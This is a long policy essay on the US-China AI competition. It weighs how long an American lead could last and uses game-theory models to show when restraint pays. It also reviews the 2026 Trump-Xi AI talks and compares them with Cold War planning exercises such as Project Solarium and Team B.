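The best argument that an early lead erodes is that knowledge spreads. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argued that a leader's progress often speeds up its competitors, because AI knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Researchers also change employers, companies release models openly, and spies may steal unreleased work.

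Competitors can learn from a company's results even when it keeps its methods secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked and redirected their efforts towards it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

The example is better evidence for a short lead than for no lead. R1 competed with a model that was already four months old, and OpenAI had used those months to work on its successors. If every breakthrough followed this pattern, China would stay close behind without ever catching up. Whether that is good enough depends on how much can happen in four months.

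Distillation has the same limit, because a company can distil only models it can reach. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Copying on that scale narrows a gap cheaply, but if an American laboratory kept its best system for its own research, competitors could not distil it.

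Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories, capital and skills that engineers learn on the job, whereas AI methods spread through papers and software. The distinction is sound, but frontier AI also runs on chips made with extreme ultraviolet lithography. Arbel and Tokson think a sustainable American lead would come from chip design, lithography, data centres and power generation. They therefore disagree less than their paper's title suggests with someone who wants the US to race ahead and supports chip controls. Both sides could accept that models spread to rivals while hardware does not, and still disagree about how much hardware matters.

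### Months behind and capability behind

The view that leads in AI erode is hardest to defend if AI can improve itself. Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will eventually limit progress. They argue that unless self-improvement is exponential, competitors will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves.

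A country that stays a fixed time behind the leader can fall further behind in capability if progress speeds up. Suppose AI software doubles in efficiency every six months and China is six months behind the United States, so Chinese software is half as efficient as American software. If automated research makes progress four times as fast in both countries, a six-month delay covers four doublings, and Chinese software is one-sixteenth as efficient. If diminishing returns instead slow progress to one doubling a year, the same delay leaves Chinese software about 70% as efficient.

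IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, and that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remains nearly as good. However, an intelligence explosion could make even a short delay matter. Analysts can therefore infer little about the balance of power from how many months China trails unless they also estimate how fast AI is improving.

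### The gap in late 2026

American models still lead, but estimates of the gap vary with the date and the method. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one capability index. Using data to about the end of 2025, it found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Stanford University's AI Index, published in April 2026, found a smaller gap. According to Business Today (2026), the Index concluded that the difference in performance had "effectively closed". It found that the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March and that the United States and China had traded the lead several times since early 2025. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published on 9 October in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record.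 Stanford's March figure was already lower, so the two probably measured different things.

A model can score almost as well as another and still be a long time behind it. If two models answer 95% and 97.6% of a test correctly, the second scores only 2.7% higher but makes about half as many mistakes. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. That lag equaled eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

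Whether Chinese AI models have caught up with American ones depends on which models are compared. China's best result of the summer came from Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that Moonshot AI announced on 16 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat the American models Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

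In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted the China scholar Samm Sacks, who called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". By November the estimates had lengthened. Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published on 12 November. Two weeks later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

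All of these figures fall within the range that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025. They do not show a lead that is steadily growing or about to disappear. They cover only announced models, so they would not reflect a lead that an American laboratory was keeping secret.

The difference in computing power is much larger. Kahl's January 2026 estimate of the two countries' shares implies a ratio of about seven to one. Wang gave the same ratio in November and wrote that the gap was still widening. He thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

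If the United States has seven times China's computing power and is only six to nine months ahead, hardware alone does not produce a very long lead. Chinese engineers have made up for much of the gap in computing power with efficient designs and distillation. That makes Anthropic's hope of a 12- to 24-month lead look ambitious, unless tighter controls also stop distillation, or self-improving AI increases the value of each chip.

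Although Wang doubts that anyone will gain a decisive lead, he has changed his mind about whether China is better placed in the long run. In an earlier essay quoted by the Lowy Institute, he warned that China might do better once computing power was no longer the main bottleneck. He still sees large Chinese advantages, above all in electricity. Since 2020, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States roughly 200. But he no longer thinks China has the better long-term position, because its chip shortage is getting worse and its laboratories work in a weak economy under a government that can turn on them.

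Sytsma's model treats each bloc as a single competitor, so it would miss China's advantage in having many strong companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Suppose each of 12 Chinese laboratories has a 10% chance of matching an American breakthrough within six months. If their chances are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 27% if there are only three laboratories. The real difference is smaller because the Chinese laboratories all face the same chip shortage, so their chances are not independent.

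### Who is ahead in using AI?

According to a JPMorganChase report, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a strategic advantage nobody can challenge, while China is betting that adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more.

China's bet looks strongest in manufacturing. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (April 2026) reported that China was installing industrial robots at nine times the American rate. The same index found private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Neither figure measures adoption directly, because a robot may use little advanced AI and much of the American investment pays for data centres and model development. The investment figure also leaves out Chinese state spending.

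Public opinion may also help China. Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Optimism makes adoption easier but doesn't guarantee it. As Ding pointed out, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at only half the American rate. China therefore seems to be ahead in factories, but the evidence that it leads across its whole economy is weak.

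### What a lead buys

A country could keep its lead for decades and gain little from it. Andrew Lohn argued in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026, that two steps separate better AI from winning. AI must first provide a specific competitive advantage, such as finding software flaws faster than an opponent can repair them. Policymakers then need a theory of victory, an account of how that advantage will bring success despite the opponent's efforts to prevent it.

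A lead in AI may add little to a country's power. Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage and finds that AI's effect can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even harmful. He expects some decisive cases, but thinks that other bottlenecks and enemy countermeasures will limit their number, and that a lead in AI may be too small and brief to produce many. CNAS adds that AGI has to perform valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. A system that designs excellent drones adds little to a country's power if human engineers can design adequate ones for less.

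Lohn describes six theories of victory, and three of them show how much the length of a lead can matter:

- *Dominance* means forcing a weaker competitor to accept one's will. Lohn considers it the main American approach to AI.
- *Denial* means preventing an adversary from achieving its goals. Export controls are one example.
- *Cooperation* means looking for gains that both sides can share, for instance by spreading the supply chain among partners.

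Dominance is the hardest outcome for a leading country to achieve, because it must stay ahead long enough to turn its AI into weapons or wealth, and the weaker country must have no effective response. Arbel and Tokson point out that China has nuclear weapons, many of them on systems that are not networked and would be hard to disable with a cyberattack. They conclude that a lasting military victory would require conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Sytsma leaves open whether a 100-fold income gap would lead to political or military dominance.

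Denial can succeed with a much shorter lead. Software that American companies repair during a six-month lead stays repaired after China catches up. A country pursuing cooperation might value a lead mainly as something to bargain with.

Someone who thinks leads erode could therefore still pursue one, provided they plan to do something useful before it ends. Supporters of the sprint view, however, have to show both that the lead will last and that dominance would work.

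### What would favour either side

Sytsma recommends watching the feedback between the gaps as well as the capabilities of new models. He suggests tracking how fast deployment grows, how much income goes into hardware, and how much developers learn from the use of their models. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| What to watch | Would favour a lasting lead | Would favour erosion |
|---|---|---|
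| The next major American breakthrough | No Chinese laboratory matches it within 18 months | Several match it within six months |
| AI research by AI | Laboratories with the best models keep speeding up relative to the rest | Returns diminish, or followers speed up just as much |
| The crackdown on distillation | China's lag grows and stays longer | China's lag soon returns to about seven months |
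| Computing power | The American advantage grows, and the lead in capability grows with it | Chinese chips approach American ones in cost and performance |
| Customers | Revenue from the best models pays for hardware that followers can't afford | Users switch to cheaper models that are nearly as good |

Some of these signs have more than one explanation. If China's lag grew after the crackdown, that would show how much its laboratories had relied on distillation, but not that the American lead was self-reinforcing. An outside advantage such as a chip ban tends to widen the gap by a similar amount each year, whereas a self-reinforcing lead widens it by more as the gap grows.

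These patterns take a long time to tell apart. Suppose American AI is 1.65 times as capable as Chinese AI, a gap of 0.5 on Sytsma's scale. If controls add 0.1 a year, American AI will be about 2.2 times as capable after three years. If the gap instead grows by 20% a year, it will be about 2.4 times as capable, and nobody could distinguish the two results with current tests. After ten years, the figures would be about 4.5 and 22. The earliest useful evidence will probably come from inside the laboratories, where developers can measure how much their newest models speed up work on the next ones.

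## Whether the rival is racing, and whether assuming so makes it race

A lasting lead is worth racing for, but how hard the United States should race also depends on what China is doing. If American officials wrongly assume that China isn't racing, the United States may fall behind for good. Assuming that China is racing when it isn't leads them to take unnecessary risks with safety and may persuade Chinese leaders to start.

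### Is China trying to build AGI?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and that AGI is not their goal (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Two months later, in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, 2026), he described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Its leaders want AI in factories, schools, hospitals and government offices, much as they once wanted computers and the internet there.

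Chinese companies do compete hard, but partly over other things. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), also by Chan, attributes this to government policy as well as to the limits companies face. A summary by the Mexican university UDLAP lists the races as efficiency (doing more with less computing power), adoption (winning more users) and physical integration (building AI into machines). Efficiency already brings in customers. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan on the podcast, said some American companies are uneasy about Chinese open models but run them anyway because they cost 5% as much as American ones.

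Delegates to the Two Sessions, China's annual political meetings, have also become less enthusiastic about AGI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* reported that some delegates supported an AGI "moonshot" one year, but that most saw AGI as a distant goal the next.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, makes the strongest case that the Chinese government does want AGI. It starts with a 2018 Politburo session at which Xi Jinping treated frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power. The city of Beijing and other local governments began writing AGI into their programmes in 2020, and the national "AI+" plan of August 2025 included targets linked to it. Jamestown argues that the leadership regards frontier research and diffusion as two parts of one strategy, each helping the other. If so, China's enthusiasm for diffusion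 doesn't show that it has given up on frontier research.

Chinese research suggests the same. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most covered routine applications, but enough dealt with possible precursors of AGI for CSET to call China's claims to be working towards it "genuine". *China's Embodied AI* (Chang, Weber and Chou, 2025) found that China supports embodied AI, which controls robots and drones, both for profit and as a path to AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports that developers in the city expose AI to real-world problems partly to make it more general. A robot on a Wuhan production line could therefore be part of either strategy.

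Official documents are harder to interpret than Jamestown's account suggests. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), an essay in his newsletter High Capacity, Chan points out that the Chinese term for AGI often means little more than "general AI". The city of Beijing's policy for promoting AGI offers the same support for computing, data and applications as ordinary AI policies do. But Chan also notes that many leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talk openly about pursuing AGI.

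The chip shortage makes China's aims harder to judge. If Chinese leaders wanted AGI but could not get enough advanced chips, their companies would build efficient models and look for practical uses. The companies would do much the same if the leaders cared only about practical uses. Suppose American officials think there is a 60% chance that China wants to race, an 80% chance that they would see a focus on efficiency if it does, and a 90% chance that they would see one if it doesn't. Seeing that focus should lower their estimate that China wants to race only from 60% to 57%. They would learn more from how Chinese laboratories divide scarce chips between training larger models and serving customers.

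CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) used four lenses and found a mix of motives and a growing interest in AGI. It adds that AGI is not "the North Star" for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. This account fits the evidence best. Some Chinese laboratories are pursuing AGI with government support, but the country has not made the all-out attempt that Aschenbrenner told Americans to assume.

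### When restraint pays

The decision rules discussed earlier treat the future as something officials cannot influence. Game theory is more useful here, because the rival is also choosing and each side's best choice may depend on the other's.

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The scores below are for one country, and the other faces the same ones.

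| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* + 2. Holding back is better only if *q* is above 2/3. Both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but a country that is only 60% sure the other will hold back should race.

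This game is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither country could do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both race.

If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3*q* + 2. That is more than 4*q* whatever *q* is, so each country should race even if it is certain the other won't. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both score 2 when they could have scored 4.

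Diplomats need to know whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, they only have to convince each side that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need a way to penalize cheating.

### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model for RAND that shows where such scores might come from. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The model has four quantities:

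- *A*, the value of AGI to the country that gets there first;
- *B*, its value to the other country, which can still adopt it;
- *x*, the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates, which is below one-half;
- *c*, the cost to each country if either accelerates, for example from misuse, war or loss of control.

If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. The expected payoffs for one country are as follows:

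| | Rival: baseline | Rival: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerated | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. The left side is what a country gains from a better chance of coming first, ignoring the danger. If *c* is larger than this gain, the game is a coordination game with the same structure as the stag hunt.

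Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If *c* is 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 66 instead of 60, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, it gets only 46 and would do better to match its rival's restraint. Given these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is greater than the gain divided by *c*. That threshold is 16 ÷ 30, or 53%, when *c* is 30, and 94% when *c* is 17.

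In the model, the dispute about whether leads last is a dispute about the size of *A* − *B*. If leads erode, the second country gets almost as much as the first, and even a moderate danger is enough to make restraint worthwhile. A sprinter and a marathoner could therefore agree on how dangerous it is to hurry and still disagree about which game the two countries are playing. If the second country did better than the first, a country should hold back whatever its rival did. Chinese leaders might believe their country would do better in second place, since its companies have been good at catching up, while American leaders believe the opposite about theirs. The model can't represent that difference because it gives both countries the same payoffs and the same beliefs.

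It also assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is already accelerating gains no safety by holding back. If a second country's acceleration added to the danger, holding back could make sense even then. In the example, it would make sense if the second country's acceleration raised the cost by more than 16.

### Repetition and verification

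Countries can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose in a series of rounds. Each round has a probability *p* of passing without AGI. Both countries then receive an interim return from ordinary AI, *C* each if both hold back and *D* each if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone receives *F*.

If each country has to stick to its first choice, mutual restraint is stable when

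((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

The longer AGI is likely to take, the less the final prize matters and the more the interim returns do.

Countries that can change course have another option. Each can promise to hold back for as long as the other does, and to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. After the terms common to both sides cancel, restraint is stable when

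*c* + (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × (*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The earlier example with *c* at 10 was a prisoner's dilemma. If *C* is 3, *D* is 2 and *F* is 5 in that example, restraint fails without the threat, however far away AGI is, because a country does better by accelerating alone both in the interim and at the end. With the threat, restraint is stable if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 59%. Above that, the game is too likely to end before the other country can punish a cheat. Two governments that want an agreement therefore have a reason to make one early.

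The threat works only if each country can detect acceleration by the other. Verification also helps in a stag hunt, because it makes each side more confident that the other will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, verification alone doesn't help, because a country that sees its rival holding back still wants to race. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even when both countries would benefit from cooperating, they need reliable ways to share information and check each other's commitments.

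### Racing without a reason to race

Many people are trying to build AI as fast as they can, but this does not prove that speed is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares AI developers to rival cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before the others, without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy soldiers.

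A simple calculation supports her doubt. Suppose the first superintelligence decides the outcome for everyone, and a country gains 1 if it builds one it can control but loses 9 if the system escapes control. If its rival is waiting, the country should build only if the chance of losing control is below 10%. Above that limit, the contest is a stag hunt. If losing control were instead 99 times as bad as winning is good, the limit would be 1%.

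The harm from losing the race doesn't affect that limit, because a country can't lose to a rival that is waiting. But it does affect how much trust restraint requires. Suppose there is a 20% chance of losing control, and each country is equally likely to win if both build. A country that would lose 1 by coming second should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If it would lose 5, it needs to be at least 71% sure. People who fear a Chinese victory are therefore right that this fear makes restraint harder, although it can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

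An advocate of racing can reply that the danger is smaller than these figures suggest. An official who puts the chance of losing control at 2%, and thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, does face a prisoner's dilemma. A better reply is that it may not matter whether the rival is mistaken. If China races because its leaders have misunderstood their own interests, the United States still faces a rival that is racing, and in a stag hunt the best response to that is to race.

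That reply assumes China's choice is fixed, and Grace objects to that assumption. She argues that people use the idea of a race both to excuse the risks they impose on others and to justify not trying to coordinate. If both countries would prefer to stop, American officials lose little by trying to arrange it while they continue to race. Some people may also have private reasons for speed, such as the founder of an AI company, who could become rich and famous by winning while everyone shares the danger. Edelman suspects that American politicians also find the idea of a race useful, partly to justify policies after the fact, but he thinks it is "more baked into the dynamic in China".

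### How an assumption can confirm itself

If American officials assume that China is racing, they may speed up American AI development and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese leaders see this, conclude that the United States is seeking a decisive lead, and put more money into AI and chips. American officials then cite that investment as proof that China was racing.

Parts of this sequence have happened. According to The Wire China, the Biden administration built its chip controls partly to secure a lead over China in AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern narrowed in 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of AI in general to China. Washington then supported American companies pursuing AGI while trying to slow China down. But belief in a race to AGI was not the only cause. Transformer notes that the first broad controls came in October 2022, a month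 before ChatGPT, and that senior officials became much more worried about AGI afterwards.

China's clearest reaction has been in hardware. Hass and his guests discussed how the controls give Chinese policymakers a strong incentive to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on foreigners. A country that only wanted to run AI in its factories would need chips too, but an American could easily take that effort as evidence that China is racing to AGI.

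Whether assuming that China is racing makes it race depends on how strongly China reacts to what the United States does. The table below uses the stag hunt scores, but China now sees the United States' choice before making its own. The probabilities are invented.

| | Chance China races if the US holds back | Chance China races if the US races | US score for holding back | US score for racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
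| China mostly reacts | 20% | 70% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| China has its own reasons to race | 60% | 70% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| China has its own reasons not to | 10% | 20% | 3.6 | 2.8 |

If China mostly reacts to what the United States does, American officials who assume a 70% chance of a Chinese race will race, those who assume 20% will hold back, and China's response will bear out both forecasts. Both groups could cite the evidence in their favour, but the first would score 2.3 when it could have scored 3.2 by holding back. Accurate predictions therefore don't justify an assumption that influences what it predicts. Officials have to ask what China would do under each American policy.

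If China has its own reasons to race, American restraint barely changes its behaviour and the United States does better by racing. If China has its own reasons not to race, American officials who assume it is racing will probably find out that they are wrong, provided they recognise the evidence.

The dates suggest that China's own reasons for its interest in AGI matter a good deal. The Politburo session took place in 2018, local AGI programmes began in 2020, and most of the papers in CSET's study appeared before the American controls of October 2022. The controls cannot have created this interest, although they may have strengthened it. Yet four years of controls and enormous American investment have not provoked an all-out Chinese attempt. One possible reason, suggested by an essay in American Affairs, is that China's leaders sincerely believe the advantage lies in open models and practical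 applications. Americans often assume instead that China favours these because it can't reach the frontier.

The assumption of a race has therefore probably sped up China's chip industry more than it has changed the country's attitude to AGI. Beijing has made AGI a higher priority, but it could be reacting to better models just as easily as to the United States.

Preparations for the worst can feed the same cycle. CNAS doubts that AGI is China's main goal, but still recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing it. It also wants Washington to be ready to steal the technology if China develops it first. These precautions may be sensible, but they would look hostile to Beijing. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels to China, and argues that officials will have to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination because they can't remove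 it.

### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and discussed AI each time. In Beijing in May, they told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government called it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House had said the two leaders agreed on the American term.

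The third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders discussed superintelligence but did not define it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

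None of these agreements requires either country to develop AI more slowly. Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma would willingly sign such agreements, and so would two countries that were in a stag hunt but did not yet trust each other. The agreements are therefore weak evidence of which game the countries are playing.

Trump's and Xi's statements are more revealing. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In RAND's terms, he appears to think that *A* − *B* is large and *c* is small, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma for him. Xi has stressed human control, and in Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump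 opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But even if Xi sees a stag hunt, his best response to a country that will race regardless is to race as well. His appeals are also weak evidence of restraint, because the country that is behind gains if the one ahead slows down.

The talks count against the simplest version of the self-confirming cycle, in which every hostile step provokes another. The United States announced its new chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China still agreed to the guardrails. But China had other reasons to stay on good terms, since the leaders also discussed tariff reductions of about $60 billion and agreed to extend their trade truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the chip curbs to test the relationship.

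The incident channel could provide better evidence. A government that warns its rival about a serious failure in one of its own models reveals something about what that model can do, and a country bent on winning would be reluctant to do that. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

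## How adopted assumptions shape policy and when they are revised

A government usually writes down its assumptions about a rival so that its departments can act on them. In October 1953 President Eisenhower's National Security Council argued about whether that was wise. Some members thought the country had to pay whatever security cost. Others, led by the Treasury and the Budget Bureau, thought overspending was itself a threat. Attorney General Herbert Brownell said that merging the two views into one statement did the president a disservice, because he needed to see both whenever he decided on a programme. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, answered that the departments needed one agreed text, and if the Council couldn't settle its differences, nobody further down would. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the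 National Security Council* (1953), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles added that staffs took every word of these papers literally, so a badly chosen phrase could wreck the whole security programme.

Cutler hoped that officials would debate in a more disciplined way if they shared a basic assumption, but Brownell feared that they would stop debating. Officials who assume that the United States is in an AI race with China face the same choice of whether to use that assumption to guide debate or to end it.

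### Project Solarium

The paper they were discussing had grown out of Project Solarium, named after the White House room where Eisenhower and Dulles conceived it that May. *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (Eisenhower, 1953) put Cutler, the CIA director and the under secretary of state in charge of the arrangements. A directing panel drew up the terms of reference. Three task forces then spent about six weeks at the National War College, each making the best case it could for its assigned strategy.

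| Task force | Strategy | Premise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, under the diplomat George Kennan | Contain the Soviet Union without much raising the risk of general war | Time can favour the free world | About $40 billion a year in the long run |
| B, under General James McCormack | Draw a line around the Soviet bloc and answer any military advance across it with general war | A clear threat will deter | No lower than existing spending |
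| C, under Admiral Richard Conolly | Break up the Soviet bloc by political, economic and covert pressure | Time is working against the United States | About $60 billion a year at first, under $45 billion by 1958 |

The organisers chose Task Force A's premise about time and wrote it into the group's instructions. Task Force C studied the Soviet threat itself and reached the opposite conclusion, as Lay (1953) recorded in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary*. The group thought the United States had five years before the Soviet Union could deal it a destructive blow, and built its timetable around that estimate. Marathoners and sprinters in the AI debate disagree about roughly the same question today.

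After the panel had criticised their drafts, the task forces presented their cases to Eisenhower and the Council on 16 July. Eisenhower said he had never attended a better staff presentation, thought the similarities mattered more than the differences, and asked the groups to combine their best features. After he left, they told Cutler they couldn't, because they disagreed about what the Russians wanted and any compromise would be "watered-down". The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) include Cutler's note that the president seemed "very put out".

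Cutler's staff had to merge the task forces' proposals, and the result, NSC 162/2, kept containment and relied heavily on the threat of nuclear retaliation. The National Security Council (1953) rejected Task Force C's main hope, judging that no major satellite could leave the Soviet bloc without Soviet consent or a war. The Council settled the October dispute by adopting a sentence both sides could accept, that the country must meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening its economy. The members then immediately disagreed about taxes, which suggests they had agreed mainly on the wording.

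Task Force C made the boldest forecasts. It expected that if the United States followed the task force's strategy, by 1965 the satellites would be free or disaffected enough to weaken the Soviet bloc, and Moscow and Beijing would be close to a final break. The United States didn't follow the strategy, so the forecasts never had a proper test. But Moscow and Beijing fell out anyway by the early 1960s, which counts against the premise that time was simply on the Soviet side. The Council had been more accurate when it wrote that basic differences might break the alliance in the long run.

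Task Force A's premise also came true, but the Soviet Union did not collapse until 1991, and its nuclear forces had grown enormously by then. A premise with no date attached is very hard to prove wrong, and for most of those 38 years supporters could have answered any critic who said this one was failing by asking for more time.

Much of Solarium's reputation came after the government released the documents in the mid-1980s, and *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023) traces how historians and officials came to admire it. Some of the historians Hudson surveyed think Eisenhower already knew roughly what he wanted and used the exercise to persuade his officials. Melvyn Leffler noted that none of the task forces argued for a relaxation of tensions with Moscow. Ionut Popescu pointed out that defence costs kept rising, which Eisenhower had not intended. Michael Gallagher found that the intelligence was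 patchy and that the experts filled the gaps with speculation, but he still valued the exercise because it slowed the government down and made its assumptions visible. That seems the fairest defence, because although Solarium didn't make anyone's forecasts reliable, it let Eisenhower hear opposing premises from people who believed in them before he chose.

### Team B

The Team B exercise of 1976 tested premises that nobody had formally chosen. American intelligence agencies put nearly all their effort into estimating what Soviet forces could do. CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on those estimates, acknowledged that analysts assumed what the Soviets intended more often than they argued for their view. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, found weaknesses in one of the estimates and proposed that outsiders examine the same evidence. George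 H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham among those who attended in August, and notes that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, another prominent hawk. The panel complained that analysts looked at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation and so missed the purpose behind them. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of the panel's report, with an introduction arguing that some of the faults it identified persist.

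The complaint about method was sound, but the panel's own premises got little scrutiny. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, a Senate Intelligence Committee report, concluded that outside review was legitimate and that the outsiders had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. It also found that the organisers had set up the exercise so that the panel on objectives reflected only one segment of opinion. *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, went further and blamed hard-liners who would not accept balanced professional judgements.

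The Senate Intelligence Committee declined to say whose estimates were right. Some of the panel's estimates have since proved inaccurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as the country actually had by that date. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that the navy might have one anyway. If analysts treat a lack of evidence for a system as a sign that it is hidden, no observation can count against their premise.

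Bush had not asked the panel to choose a policy, so its influence is harder to trace than Solarium's. *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examined whether the panel contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. It may have, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 would probably have increased military spending anyway. With little extra effort, the organisers could have improved the exercise by adding a second outside panel of people who thought Soviet aims were modest. Bush would then have seen how much of each panel's conclusion came from the evidence and how much from its members' prior views.

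### The race axiom in American policy

Hudson knew of no later president who had repeated Solarium, and the United States adopted its main axiom about AI without a similar exercise. American defence and technology circles began to worry in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, the commission called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

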